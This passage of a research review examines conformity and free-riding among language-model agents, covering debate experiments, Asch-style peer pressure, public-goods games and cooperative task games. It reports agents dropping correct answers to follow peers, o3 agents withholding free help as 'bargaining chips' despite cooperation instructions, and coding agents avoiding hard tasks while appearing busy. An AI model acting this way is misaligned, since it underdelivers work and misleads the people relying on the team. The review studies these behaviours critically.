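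That comparison favours mixing, because Qwen was the most uniform of the three families. All-Ministral teams had effective sizes of 1.39, 2.45 and 1.56 on the same tasks, all higher than the mixed teams', though the first two figures come from larger sets of questions. Better evidence comes from within the mixed teams, where two agents from the same family agreed 82% of the time after debating, compared with 76% for two agents from different families. The difference is consistent across all the pairings, but not large.

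More varied teams weren't reliably more accurate. The mixed team of 30 scored 32.0% on GSM-Hard, against 26.4% for the all-Qwen team, but it scored lower on MMLU-Hard (44.5% against 57.9%) and GPQA Diamond (30.3% against 31.8%). The comparison is rough because the mixed teams answered only 200 questions per task, but the 13-point gap on MMLU-Hard is hard to dismiss. Adding a different model can add new mistakes as well as new correct answers.

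*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) similarly explains team performance by the number of non-redundant lines of reasoning, which it calls effective channels, rather than by the number of agents. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) adds that variety helps only if the team is good enough at selecting among its members' answers. An agent below the team's average may supply the one correct answer, but if the team can't recognise it, the agent mainly lowers the average.

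Choosing agents that complement each other seems more promising than mixing them at random. Zhao and colleagues made many slightly altered copies of one model and picked four that together covered as many practice questions as possible. Over five runs, debates among these agents beat ordinary debates by an average of 1.0 to 2.0 points, depending on the model and the selection method.

Discussion removed much of that variety. In one of these Qwen3-4B teams, at least one of the four agents initially had the right answer on 84% of questions from a different benchmark, while a vote got 72% right. After five rounds of discussion, both figures were 76%. Some right answers that had been outvoted now won the vote, but on the remaining questions no agent had the right answer.

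## Agents that give up their own answer to agree with peers

An agent in a debate may drop its own answer and adopt its teammates' for several reasons. Their reasoning may have persuaded it, it may have copied their answer without weighing the reasons, or it may never have worked the problem out itself. Only copying and skipping the work count as free-riding, because an agent that follows an argument and accepts it has done some work for the team. The agent might also have changed its answer just because it was asked again, whatever its teammates had answered.

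A transcript rarely shows which of these happened. Many experiments designed to distinguish them borrow from the psychologist Solomon Asch, who in the 1950s asked people which of three lines matched another, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. People went along with the actors about a third of the time. In the versions for language models, a researcher often writes the actors' answers as text.

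### Changing an answer with and without peers

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used real teammates in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, and disagreed on about a thousand of them. Each agent then answered the disputed questions again in three separate calls, each starting from its first answer. In one call, it reconsidered without seeing the other agents' responses. In another, it saw the other four agents' answers but not their reasons, and in the third it saw both. The table sorts the 5,200 cases, one for each agent on each disputed question.

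| What the agent did | Cases | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer with no peers in view | 1,923 | 37.0 |
| Kept its answer alone, but adopted a peer's bare answer | 960 | 18.5 |
| Adopted a peer's answer only after reading the peers' reasoning | 487 | 9.4 |
| Changed in some other way | 143 | 2.8 |
| Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4 |

Hao and colleagues use the term "strict conformity" for the 960 cases, which make up 29.3% of those in which the agent had kept its answer when reconsidering alone. These cases are the most likely to be copying, because the agent had no reasons to weigh, while the 487 cases are the most likely to be persuasion.

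The influence of peers would have looked much larger without the call in which agents reconsidered alone. Agents changed 2,436 answers after seeing their peers' bare answers. In 1,342 of those cases, the same agent also changed its answer when it reconsidered alone, though not always to the same new answer.

One call is a rough test of whether an agent would have changed its answer anyway. On another set of questions, three identical calls to GPT-4o disagreed 22% of the time, even at the lowest setting for randomness. Some of the 960 agents may therefore have switched to a peer's answer by chance. The method can also miss copying, because it counts every agent that changed its answer alone as having reconsidered. The problem is worse for less stable models such as Qwen3-Plus, which changed 74% of its answers when it reconsidered alone and only 48% when it saw its peers' answers.

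Copying bare answers did slightly more good than harm. Among the 960 cases, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. The 487 agents that held out until they saw reasoning did slightly worse, with 146 corrections and 166 new errors. (Other research points the other way on copying. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a study in which wrong peers did more damage than right peers did good.)

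Following the majority can be sensible. Suppose a question has two options and four agents each have a 60% chance of being right, with unrelated mistakes. If an agent finds that the other three all chose the other option, the odds that they are right are 1.5³ to 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, a probability of about 69%. Switching improves the agent's own accuracy but not the team's, because the three would have outvoted it anyway. If two of the three had copied the third, their agreement would count as only one independent opinion, and the odds would be even.

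In the experiment, a majority vote on the agents' first answers got 76.22% of the 4,900 questions right. The vote got 77.35% right after the agents had reconsidered alone, and the same percentage after they had read each other's reasoning, which used 57% more text. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading peers' reasoning corrected 107 of the team's answers and made 107 others wrong.

### Does the written reasoning show persuasion?

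An agent may change its answer after reading an argument without having followed it. In a separate test, Hao and colleagues showed models a fixed wrong answer from one peer and varied the text that came with it. They chose questions on which GPT-4o had looked easy to mislead, so the rates are higher than in an ordinary debate. GPT-4o adopted the bare answer 64% of the time. The rate rose to 78% when the answer came with generic text that didn't address the problem, and to 87% when it came with a plausible but wrong argument. Some of what looks like persuasion in GPT-4o is therefore a response to text that merely resembles an argument. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer model, adopted the bare answer 20% of the time. Adding generic text lowered that rate to 12%, while adding a plausible but wrong argument instead raised it to 37%.

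The explanation an agent writes for its new answer isn't good evidence either. In *Who Convinced Whom*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) forced agents to answer right after reading their peers' messages, before writing any reasoning. When Qwen3.5-9B agents went on to change their answers in a debate, the forced answer already matched the new one 65.4% of the time, compared with 22.3% when they changed their answers with no peers in view. Two other models showed the same pattern, with 52.4% against 35.4% and 48.5% against 12.6%.

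So in many of these debates, the agent had settled on its new answer before it wrote the argument for it. It may have copied its peers, or it may have been persuaded while reading their arguments and written its justification afterwards. The second explanation is plausible because Batra and colleagues found that peers' reasoning generally moved agents more than their bare answers did, though the balance varied between models.

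Arbitrary labels give clearer evidence of copying because a label contains no argument. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 models the answers of seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. Without group labels, the models switched to that answer 13.3% of the time. The rate rose to 16.4% when the prompt put the model and its peers in "Group Blue", and fell to 4.2% when it put the peers in "Group Green". Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the rate without labels to 6.7% and removed most of the labels' effect.

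### What an agent still represents after giving in

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked inside the model instead of at its text. They used two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. To answer "Madrid", a model first has to identify Spain, which they call the bridge. Nobody in the conversation mentions Spain. The agent first answers alone. If it is right, three scripted peers all give a wrong answer that belongs to another country, such as Rome, and a moderator then asks the agent again.

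A language model computes its next word in a series of layers, each passing a long list of numbers to the next. A lens translates those numbers into words. Ni and Zou used a recent lens, the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a layer makes the model more likely to produce. They applied it at the point where the agent begins its second answer. They counted a hit in a layer if the bridge ranked among the top 100 of the more than 128,000 word pieces in the model's vocabulary. They subtracted the hit rate of an unrelated bridge, so a score of 0 means that the agent's own bridge reached the top 100 no more often than the unrelated one.

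Researchers making measurements like this can choose among a model's dozens of layers, and a signal may turn up in some of them by luck. Ni and Zou therefore pre-registered the study. For each model, they used one set of facts to choose the layers, the kinds of fact and the hypotheses, and committed to those choices before testing the model on facts with different bridges. They changed the rule for choosing layers between models, but recorded each change before the test.

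They also repeated the experiment with the agent's first answer replaced by "(answer submitted)", to check whether the agent was just reading the bridge from its own earlier text.

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible (%) | Gave in, first answer hidden (%) | Bridge score, visible | Bridge score, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8 | 89 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39 | 73 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
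| Gemma-4-E4B | 25 | 36 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 | 71 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The bridge scores were measured on agents that had just switched to their peers' answer. In three of the four models, these agents still represented the bridge, the step that led to their original answer. When the original answer was hidden, agents in all four models represented it, so they must have worked out the bridge again from the question.

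These agents had solved the problem, since only agents that first answered correctly entered the second round. It is less certain that they copied their peers rather than being persuaded by them. A model that reads "Sagrada Familia" may compute "Spain" automatically, whatever it then concludes. Ni and Zou accept this, and claim only that the agent represents the bridge fact (here, "Spain"), not that the agent believes it.

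Ni and Zou got somewhat better evidence by taking agents that had given in and pushing their internal activations towards the original bridge. In Qwen3.5-4B, at the best strength, this restored the original answer in 41% of cases, compared with 8% when they pushed towards an unrelated bridge. In Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 19% and 9%. The intervention had no effect in Gemma or Llama. The test was exploratory, and they picked the strength after seeing the results, but in the smaller Qwen model at least, the abandoned route to the answer was still usable.

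Llama's score of 0.03 doesn't show that its agents were persuaded. In a check on the method, a coordinator ordered agents to report a particular wrong answer whatever they thought, and no one gave them a reason to change their minds. Three of the four models still scored 0.04 or less.

The jump from 8% to 89% in Qwen3.5-4B wasn't one of the pre-registered hypotheses, but the comparison is well controlled because the two versions use the same questions and differ only in the text of the agent's first turn. The format may explain the jump. The model was continuing a written transcript in the voice of one agent, so it would naturally repeat "Madrid" if the transcript showed that agent answering "Madrid", and write "Rome" if the only answers shown were three copies of "Rome". Llama, which used a chat format, moved the other way, from 90% to 71%. A low rate of giving in may reflect consistency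 with earlier text more than confidence in the working.

A simpler way to compare agents' public answers with their own views is to ask them in private. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reports groups in which most agents conformed in public but dissented in private. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, found the opposite when three planted agents kept repeating a false claim to seven others. The seven gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. Public discussion can therefore make agreement look stronger or weaker than it is.

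### Simulated reviewers who agree on a false answer

*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, by Dahlia Shehata and Ming Li, makes the most direct claim that language models loaf. It covers 22,500 runs with three models. In each run, the model had to follow three linked entries through a long computer log to find an identification code. The prompt also contained a false code. In some runs, the model was told that a team of named AI reviewers would check its answer. If there were two or more reviewers, it was also told that they had already agreed on the false code.

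The background text came from three benchmarks: GAIA (questions for general assistants), SWE-bench (software bugs) and Multi-Challenge (long conversations). The models attempted only the log puzzle, not the benchmarks' own tasks, so a score "on GAIA" is a score on the log puzzle surrounded by GAIA text. The table gives the share of correct answers by number of reviewers.

| Model and background text | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
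|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, GAIA | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.4, SWE-bench | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.4, Multi-Challenge | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GAIA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Multi-Challenge | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

When the prompt contained the false code but no reviewers, the models almost never chose it. Adding a single reviewer with no stated opinion also made little difference, except to GPT-5.4 on Multi-Challenge. Accuracy mostly fell only when the prompt described an agreement. The reviewers gave no reasons, so the models can't have been following an argument. The order of the reviewers' names also mattered. On GAIA, GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 when the prompt listed Claude before GPT and 0.61 when it listed GPT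 first.

Shehata and Li define the loafing rate as the share of runs in which the model adopts the false code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 0.00 at every group size. It still failed about half of the Multi-Challenge puzzles, but just as many with no reviewers.

#### Right reasoning, wrong answer

On SWE-bench, GPT-5.4 often cited the right log entries and then reported the false code. A judge model scored each reasoning trace from 1 to 5 by how many of the three linked facts it cited. The average score with two reviewers was 3.40. Shehata and Li divide this by 5 to get 0.68, subtract the accuracy of 0.23, and report a gap of 0.45 between reasoning and answer.

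That calculation slightly overstates the gap, since a trace that cites nothing still gets 0.2. Counting from the bottom of the scale gives a reasoning score of 0.60 and a gap of 0.37. Even if every correct run had a perfect trace, the incorrect ones would have to average about 2.9 out of 5, so many of them had assembled at least part of the chain. In those runs, the model seems more likely to have copied an answer than to have never worked the problem out. Shehata and Li go further and write that the model "sycophantically lies" to appease the group, but neither the traces nor the scores can support that claim about motive.

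#### Adopting the false code or disengaging

A model can also fail without adopting the false code, which Shehata and Li call disengagement. They report that GPT-5.4 fails by adoption on SWE-bench and by disengagement on GAIA and Multi-Challenge. This distinction is useful because a later check can compare a specific wrong code with the log, but has nothing to compare when a run never commits to a code.

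Their evidence is that the judge often labelled the model's stance as "ignored". But in GAIA runs without reviewers, 92% of GPT-5.4's runs had that label and every run was correct. A model can solve the puzzle by ignoring a false code.

A better measure of disengagement is the share of runs that neither found the right code nor adopted the false one. With two reviewers, this was about 3% on SWE-bench, 12% on GAIA and 34% on Multi-Challenge. About four fifths of the failures on GAIA therefore came from adopting the false code. Disengagement was most common, at 68% of runs, on Multi-Challenge with one reviewer who had endorsed nothing. Perhaps the model responded to the background conversation instead of the puzzle. Claude's failures on the same texts, even with no reviewers, are consistent with this explanation.

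#### Is it loafing?

In people, social loafing means a drop in effort, which this experiment infers from accuracy and the model's written reasoning rather than measuring directly. On GAIA with no reviewers, GPT-5.4's reasoning traces scored 1.07 out of 5, while its answers were 100% correct. A model can therefore solve a problem completely and still write a thin trace, as Shehata and Li acknowledge.

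The reviewers are also only described in the prompt. Shehata and Li argue that this makes little difference, because a real teammate's message would reach the model as text too. That is a fair point about conformity, but the prompt says that reviewers whose job is to correct errors have unanimously settled on an answer. A model that then reports their answer may be deferring to what looks like an authoritative correction rather than leaving the work to others.

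The paper also presents a "Sovereignty Decay Law",

S = S₀ × e^(−(H/γ) × L)

where S is the chance that the model sticks to its own conclusion, S₀ is that chance with no reviewers, H is the difficulty of the task, γ is the model's resilience and L is the social pressure. The exponential shape comes from assuming that each extra unit of pressure removes the same fraction of what is left. Shehata and Li say that the data don't single out this form. They also estimate S by accuracy and infer from accuracy which reviewers exert more pressure, so the law partly explains accuracy by itself.

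Under the law, adding a reviewer to a group always increases the pressure. In five of the six combinations of model and text where accuracy fell, it was lowest with two reviewers and partly recovered with more. Shehata and Li reply that the larger groups also had a different mix of reviewers. The recovery therefore doesn't refute the law, but the results by group size can't support it either.

### Newer models, and answers that nobody can check

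*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six newer models: GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model first filled in the blank in a sentence 100 times, to measure how often it chose each word. It then chose from several words, with and without a list showing that other participants had all picked a word it chose less often.

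All six models shifted towards the group. When the group's word was one the model sometimes wrote itself, ten participants raised that word's share of the choices by an average of 49 percentage points. The increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The average increase was 30 points for a word the model had never written but that meant nearly the same as its favourite, and zero for a word with a quite different meaning. Five participants were enough to produce most of the effect.

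The test used only ten sentences, and several words fit each blank about equally well. In one sentence, the blank is an adjective describing the destruction of the rainforest. The results show that newer models still respond to the number of peers alone when the group's answer is plausible. They aren't evidence of free-riding, because a model that gives up "relentless" for a near-synonym hasn't made its answer worse. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a group could lead a model far from its own view in a series of small, plausible steps, but they didn't test this.

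Models seem much more likely to give up a correct answer when they can't check it. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open-weight models on questions that each had first answered correctly alone. When four peers agreed on a wrong answer, the models gave up 22.8% of their correct answers on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, 54.8% on hard science questions, and 71.0% on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts. Some of the correct multiple-choice answers were probably lucky guesses. For MMLU answers that the models had already kept when one peer gave a wrong answer, the rate was 14.7%.

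It would be harsh to call all of this free-riding. If the question is the date of a minor event, a model either recalls it or doesn't, so an agent that adopts a peer's answer hasn't skipped any reasoning.

Telling models to resist their peers also makes them reject good corrections. One method, a prompt to reflect on the answer, raised the share of right answers that models kept on MMLU by 7.9 points, but lowered the share of correct suggestions they accepted by 15.3 points. Only reasoning step by step before answering raised both shares, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, on MMLU subjects where the models could usually derive the answer. On the science questions and obscure facts, it had the same trade-off as the other methods.

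### When a lone dissenter should overrule the vote

An agent that doesn't give in can still be outvoted. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao et al., 2026) ran debates among three models from different companies on 1,754 questions. After two rounds, the models were still split two to one on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of those (25.5%). A rule that sided with the dissenter only when the dissenter was right would have added 10 percentage points to the team's accuracy.

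Each mistaken overruling can cancel a correct one, so a rule has to be right more than half the time to be sure of helping. Always trusting the dissenter would therefore be a disaster, and He and colleagues put the cost at 19 points. (Their count assumes that the majority was right whenever the dissenter was wrong. Where both were wrong, overruling costs nothing, so the true loss may be smaller.)

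Minority Sentinel is a small statistical classifier that uses 22 features of the debate, such as whether the dissenter kept its position throughout, how many of the majority had switched sides, and how often agents endorsed each other's reasoning. GPT-4o produces eight of the features by grading the arguments without knowing the answer.

The classifier overruled the majority 48 times and was right in 39, a net gain of 30 questions or 1.71 points. GPT-4o, asked to judge the debates directly, made 70 correct overrulings and 94 mistaken ones, so the team would have done better without it. He and colleagues attribute this to blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debaters. It may also have overruled the majority too often.

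The gain is modest and probably somewhat overstated, because He and colleagues tuned the classifier's threshold separately for each of six benchmarks, using the same predictions they then scored it on. With one threshold for all six, the best gain was 1.08 points, or about 19 questions. The classifier worked best on school mathematics, where all 11 of its overrulings were right, presumably because a dissenter can point to a specific error in the arithmetic. On a common-sense test it was right three times out of five.

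### Recording answers before the discussion

Minority Sentinel can only help agents that still disagree with the majority when the debate ends. If the agent with the right answer has already joined the majority, the final vote is unanimous, so Minority Sentinel has no split to examine.

Copying is even harder to notice when an agent takes a correct answer from the majority, because the outcome of the vote doesn't change and the agent's record looks as good as its teammates'.

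To expose the copying, researchers have to record each agent's answer before it reads anyone else's. If an agent gets 50 of 100 questions right at first and 85 after the discussion, and nearly all of the extra 35 are answers a teammate had already given, the agent has mostly been copying. An agent that gets 85 right from the start may be redundant, but it didn't copy those answers. Collecting the initial answers needs no extra step in a standard debate, because the agents already answer alone in the opening round.

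GPT-4o changed 37% of its answers to disputed questions even with no peers in view, so comparing an agent's first answer with its later one isn't enough to show that peers caused a change. Attributing the change to peers also requires a second answer from the same starting point, generated without peers, which takes extra compute.

Asking for a first answer can also change how the agent behaves. Ni and Zou tested agents that heard from their peers before answering. Qwen3.5-4B then gave in on 62% of questions, compared with 8% when it had answered first and could see its answer. For Llama, the figures were 60% and 90%. Adding an opening round to a system that normally lacks one could therefore make its agents look much more or much less independent than they usually are. Researchers can avoid this by collecting the first answer in a separate call and keeping it out of the agent's conversation.

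## Agents that withhold work or help

Economists usually reserve "free-riding" for cases where an individual benefits from holding back. The debating agents gained nothing by copying the majority, because none of them had an individual reward.

### What holding back pays

The standard experiment is the public-goods game. Four players each start with 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it equally among the four, whatever each of them gave. If cᵢ is the contribution of player *i*, that player ends up with

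20 − cᵢ + 1.6 × (c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄) / 4

Each token put in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, including the one who gave it. The giver therefore loses 0.6 tokens, while the group gains 0.6. If everyone gives everything, each player ends up with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody gives. But if one player keeps everything while the other three give everything, that player ends up with 44 tokens and the others with 24 each.

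A player does better by keeping a token, whatever the others do. Everyone giving nothing is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, the only combination of choices from which no player can gain by switching alone. The group's total is 128 tokens with four contributors and 116 with three, so it doesn't reveal a single free-rider very clearly.

### Reasoning models that kept their tokens

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran a version of this game with seven language-model agents over 15 rounds, again with a multiplier of 1.6. In each round, each agent first chose one of two groups, each with its own pot. In one of the groups, members could also spend tokens to reward or punish each other, and each token spent on punishment took three tokens from the target. The prompts gave the rules and the history of play but no goal.

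In the table, a decision counts as free-riding if the agent gave 5 or fewer of its 20 tokens. The last five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding decisions (%) | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0 | 45.7 |
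| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3 | 39.8 |

The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run, and o3-mini at lower effort settings mostly gave about half its tokens every round. The evidence for heavy free-riding over repeated runs therefore comes only from o1-mini. It explained that giving nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff", which is correct. Nobody had asked it to earn anything for the group, so it was giving the textbook solution to the game, not disobeying an instruction.

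Earnings don't reliably show which models free-rode. GPT-4o-mini teams had no free-riders but earned less than o1-preview, which free-rode half the time. Punishment probably explains this. An agent earns 40 tokens a round if nobody gives or punishes, and each token given adds 0.6 to the group's total. Rewards only move tokens between agents, but each punishment token destroys 4 (1 from the sender and 3 from the target). GPT-4o agents gave an average of 13.7 tokens a round and almost never punished, so they should have earned about 40 + 0.6 × 13.7 = 48.2, which is close to what they did earn. The same calculation gives 48.9 for GPT-4o-mini, 7.5 more than its agents earned. About two punishment tokens per agent per round would account for the difference.

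*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) also found that reasoning models cooperated less, but this doesn't seem to be true of such models in general. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People in public-goods games give 37.7% of their tokens on average. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), three newer reasoning models cooperated about 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones.

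### Refusing help that costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents lose nothing by helping each other. Ten agents running on the same model play 20 rounds, with 100 pieces of information initially divided among them. Each agent always has two open tasks, each requiring four particular pieces, and a public directory lists who holds what. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks as often as it likes. It keeps a copy of any piece it sends. Every agent is instructed in its prompt to maximise the whole system's revenue and to cooperate.

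The best policy is to ask for every missing piece, send whatever anyone requests and submit at once. Pieces requested in one round arrive in time for the next, so each agent can finish two tasks every two rounds, or about 200 tasks for the team. A simple program that followed this policy averaged 204, and the scores below are percentages of that ceiling.

Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time to separate inability from unwillingness. If a team still does badly when the system sends all the requests, its agents are presumably not answering them. If a team does badly when the system answers every request, its agents can't be asking or submitting properly. The last two columns show how much the number of finished tasks rose with two remedies.

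| Model | Normal play (%) | Requests automated (%) | Replies automated (%) | Gain from explicit steps (%) | Gain from bonus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 6 | −5 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 | 25 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 | 78 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 | 99 | 75 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 | 21 | 10 |
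| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 | 83 | 191 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 | 64 | 20 |

Both o3 and Gemini-2.5-Flash score badly in normal play, for nearly opposite reasons. Gemini-2.5-Flash shares what it has but is bad at asking and submitting. When replies are automated, o3 reaches 95% of the ceiling, but automating requests doesn't help it, so it seems to be able to do the work but fail to share what it has.

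In normal play, o3 agents answered about 60% of requests. A task needs four pieces, so if four other agents hold them and each sends its piece 60% of the time, all four arrive on the first attempt only 13% of the time (0.6⁴).

#### Why this isn't ordinary free-riding

Unlike a player in the public-goods game, who gains 0.6 by keeping a token, an agent in this game gains nothing by withholding information, because sending it is free and the sender still has it afterwards. An agent that cared only about its own revenue would be indifferent between sending and refusing, and one that followed its instructions would always send. The lazy player in the mazes also saved nothing by standing still, but it had learned to do so in training, whereas these models had not been trained on this game.

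o3 seems to have treated the game as a negotiation. In the private notes that the agents wrote each round, 39% of o3's entries mentioned withholding, leverage or putting its own needs first. One said that a piece "will be a great bargaining chip." For Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, the figure was 0%. Bargaining might make sense against partners who refuse to give anything away, but here every agent was a copy of the same model, so a team of o3 agents was ten negotiators waiting for each other to move first.

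Withholding explains part of o3's result, but its agents also submitted only 45% of the tasks for which they already held every piece. Submitting the rest would have raised the team's total from 34 finished tasks to roughly 77, which is still just 38% of the ceiling.

The diagnosis is much less convincing for o3-mini, which Yadav and colleagues also classify as unwilling. Its score fell from 50% to 17% when the system took over the requests, but an agent that ignores requests should do no worse when more of them arrive. o3-mini also answered 95% of requests in normal play, and only 0.1% of its notes contained that kind of language. The automatic messages may have interfered with its own tasks, since it submitted far fewer of the tasks it could have finished.

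#### Steps, bonuses and hidden scores

Yadav and colleagues tried telling agents the best policy in three steps: request what you need, send what others request, and submit as soon as you can. They also tried paying the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared, a tenth of what a task earned, so that even a selfish agent had a reason to help. They conclude that explicit steps help models that struggle to execute, and that bonuses help models that hold back.

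The bonus raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 100, a larger gain than the explicit steps produced. But GPT-5-mini and o3-mini, the other two supposedly unwilling models, gained more from the steps, which isn't so surprising because one of the steps tells agents to send what others request.

A third remedy was to hide from each agent the other agents' revenues, the public system messages and its own earlier notes. This raised GPT-5-mini's output by 49% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%, possibly because Sonnet had been using the public information to coordinate.

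All eight models are old by late 2026, and eight is a small sample for the claim that capability doesn't predict cooperation. But o3 did much worse than the weaker o3-mini, which is a good reason not to assume that more capable models cooperate more.

### Hard tasks and unshared facts

Agents can also withhold work when they build software together. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, ran groups of coding agents without a hierarchy and found that they avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. No agent took responsibility for the hard problems, so work went on for long periods without progress, even though the team would have looked busy in a log of changes. Cursor then split the agents into planners and workers.

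Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes swarms of agents that each built a computer game over 12 hours. Agents running on two of the newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, got most of their changes accepted into the shared code, but they did so by hardly working together. The typical agent avoided conflicts by keeping to its own files, so a high rate of accepted changes is weak evidence that the agents helped each other.

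Anthropic also gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two possible investments. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one agent held should have decided the choice. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on other models 17% to 36% of the time. The other models' groups did worse than the 50% expected from guessing because the shared facts misled them. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. The score alone doesn't show whether an agent never mentioned its fact or mentioned it and then dropped the point.

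An agent can also stop working for a good reason. In another experiment, three agents were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language, and most runs began with the agents sabotaging each other. In some runs, two of the three eventually gave up and refused to escalate. They ended the run idle, but continuing would have meant more sabotage.

### Owners who supply a cheaper model

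When different companies run the members of a team, an agent's owner may be the one who gains from free-riding. *Achilles Heel of Distributed Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies teams whose members run on other people's servers, and uses the term "free ride" for a provider that charges for one model and secretly runs a cheaper one. This is free-riding in the economist's sense, since the provider saves money and the whole team bears the loss, though the agent itself may be working as hard as it can.

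The honest teams ran on GPT-4o, and the substitutes were three progressively weaker Llama models. The less resilient teams usually lost less than 10% of their performance with the strongest substitute, Llama 3.1-70B, but could lose more than 60% with the weakest, Llama 2-7B.

The role mattered at least as much as the model. On programming tasks, replacing the model in the most important role lowered three teams' performance by 20%, 78% and 79%, while replacing it in any one other role left their scores unchanged. Once the model in the key role had been replaced, adding more free-riders did little further damage. In a debating team, a weak moderator alone caused a drop of about 80%, and weakening other roles as well added only 8% more. In a second team, the extra loss depended on which other role was weakened. Adding a weak critic to a team with a weak programmer did far more harm than adding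 a weak evaluator.

A customer would notice a loss of 80%, but would probably miss small losses. Working alone on 175 general-knowledge questions, GPT-4o got 145 right and Llama 3.1-70B got 141. Chance can easily change a score on a test of that length by five questions. The customer may also have no score from an honest team for comparison. A provider who wanted to save money without getting caught would put a fairly good substitute in a minor role, where the team score is least informative.

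Even when a team clearly fails, it may be hard to tell which agent caused the failure. In *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2026), agents managed a shared resource. Cooperative teams kept it going for all 12 rounds, while uncooperative behaviour could cause a team to collapse within one to seven rounds. Language models meant to detect this behaviour caught some kinds and largely missed others.

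### Paying each agent for its own output

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, tried to design a reward under which holding back never pays. Their method, MAC-SPGG, has language models work on a task one after another. Each writes a single contribution after reading either the previous agent's output or everything written so far. The last agent's output is the team's answer. Agent *i* then receives

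Rᵢ = −ℓᵢ + (ρ/n) × C − P × [C < B] + γ × (cᵢ/B) × C

Here ℓᵢ is the burden of the agent's work, such as the text it had to process, and C is the score of the final answer. The second term gives each of the *n* agents an equal share of the benefit, with ρ setting its size. The bracket equals 1 if the score falls below a threshold B and 0 otherwise, so every agent receives a penalty P when the team fails. The last term, which is new, rewards an agent for the quality of its own output, cᵢ, and rewards it more when the team also does well.

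In the four-player game, a player who gives a token loses 1 and gets back 0.4. If the experimenter adds a bonus of 0.7 for each token given, the player gets back 1.1, so even a selfish player gives everything. Someone would have to fund that bonus in an experiment with real money, but in training the designer can add it to the reward without any funding.

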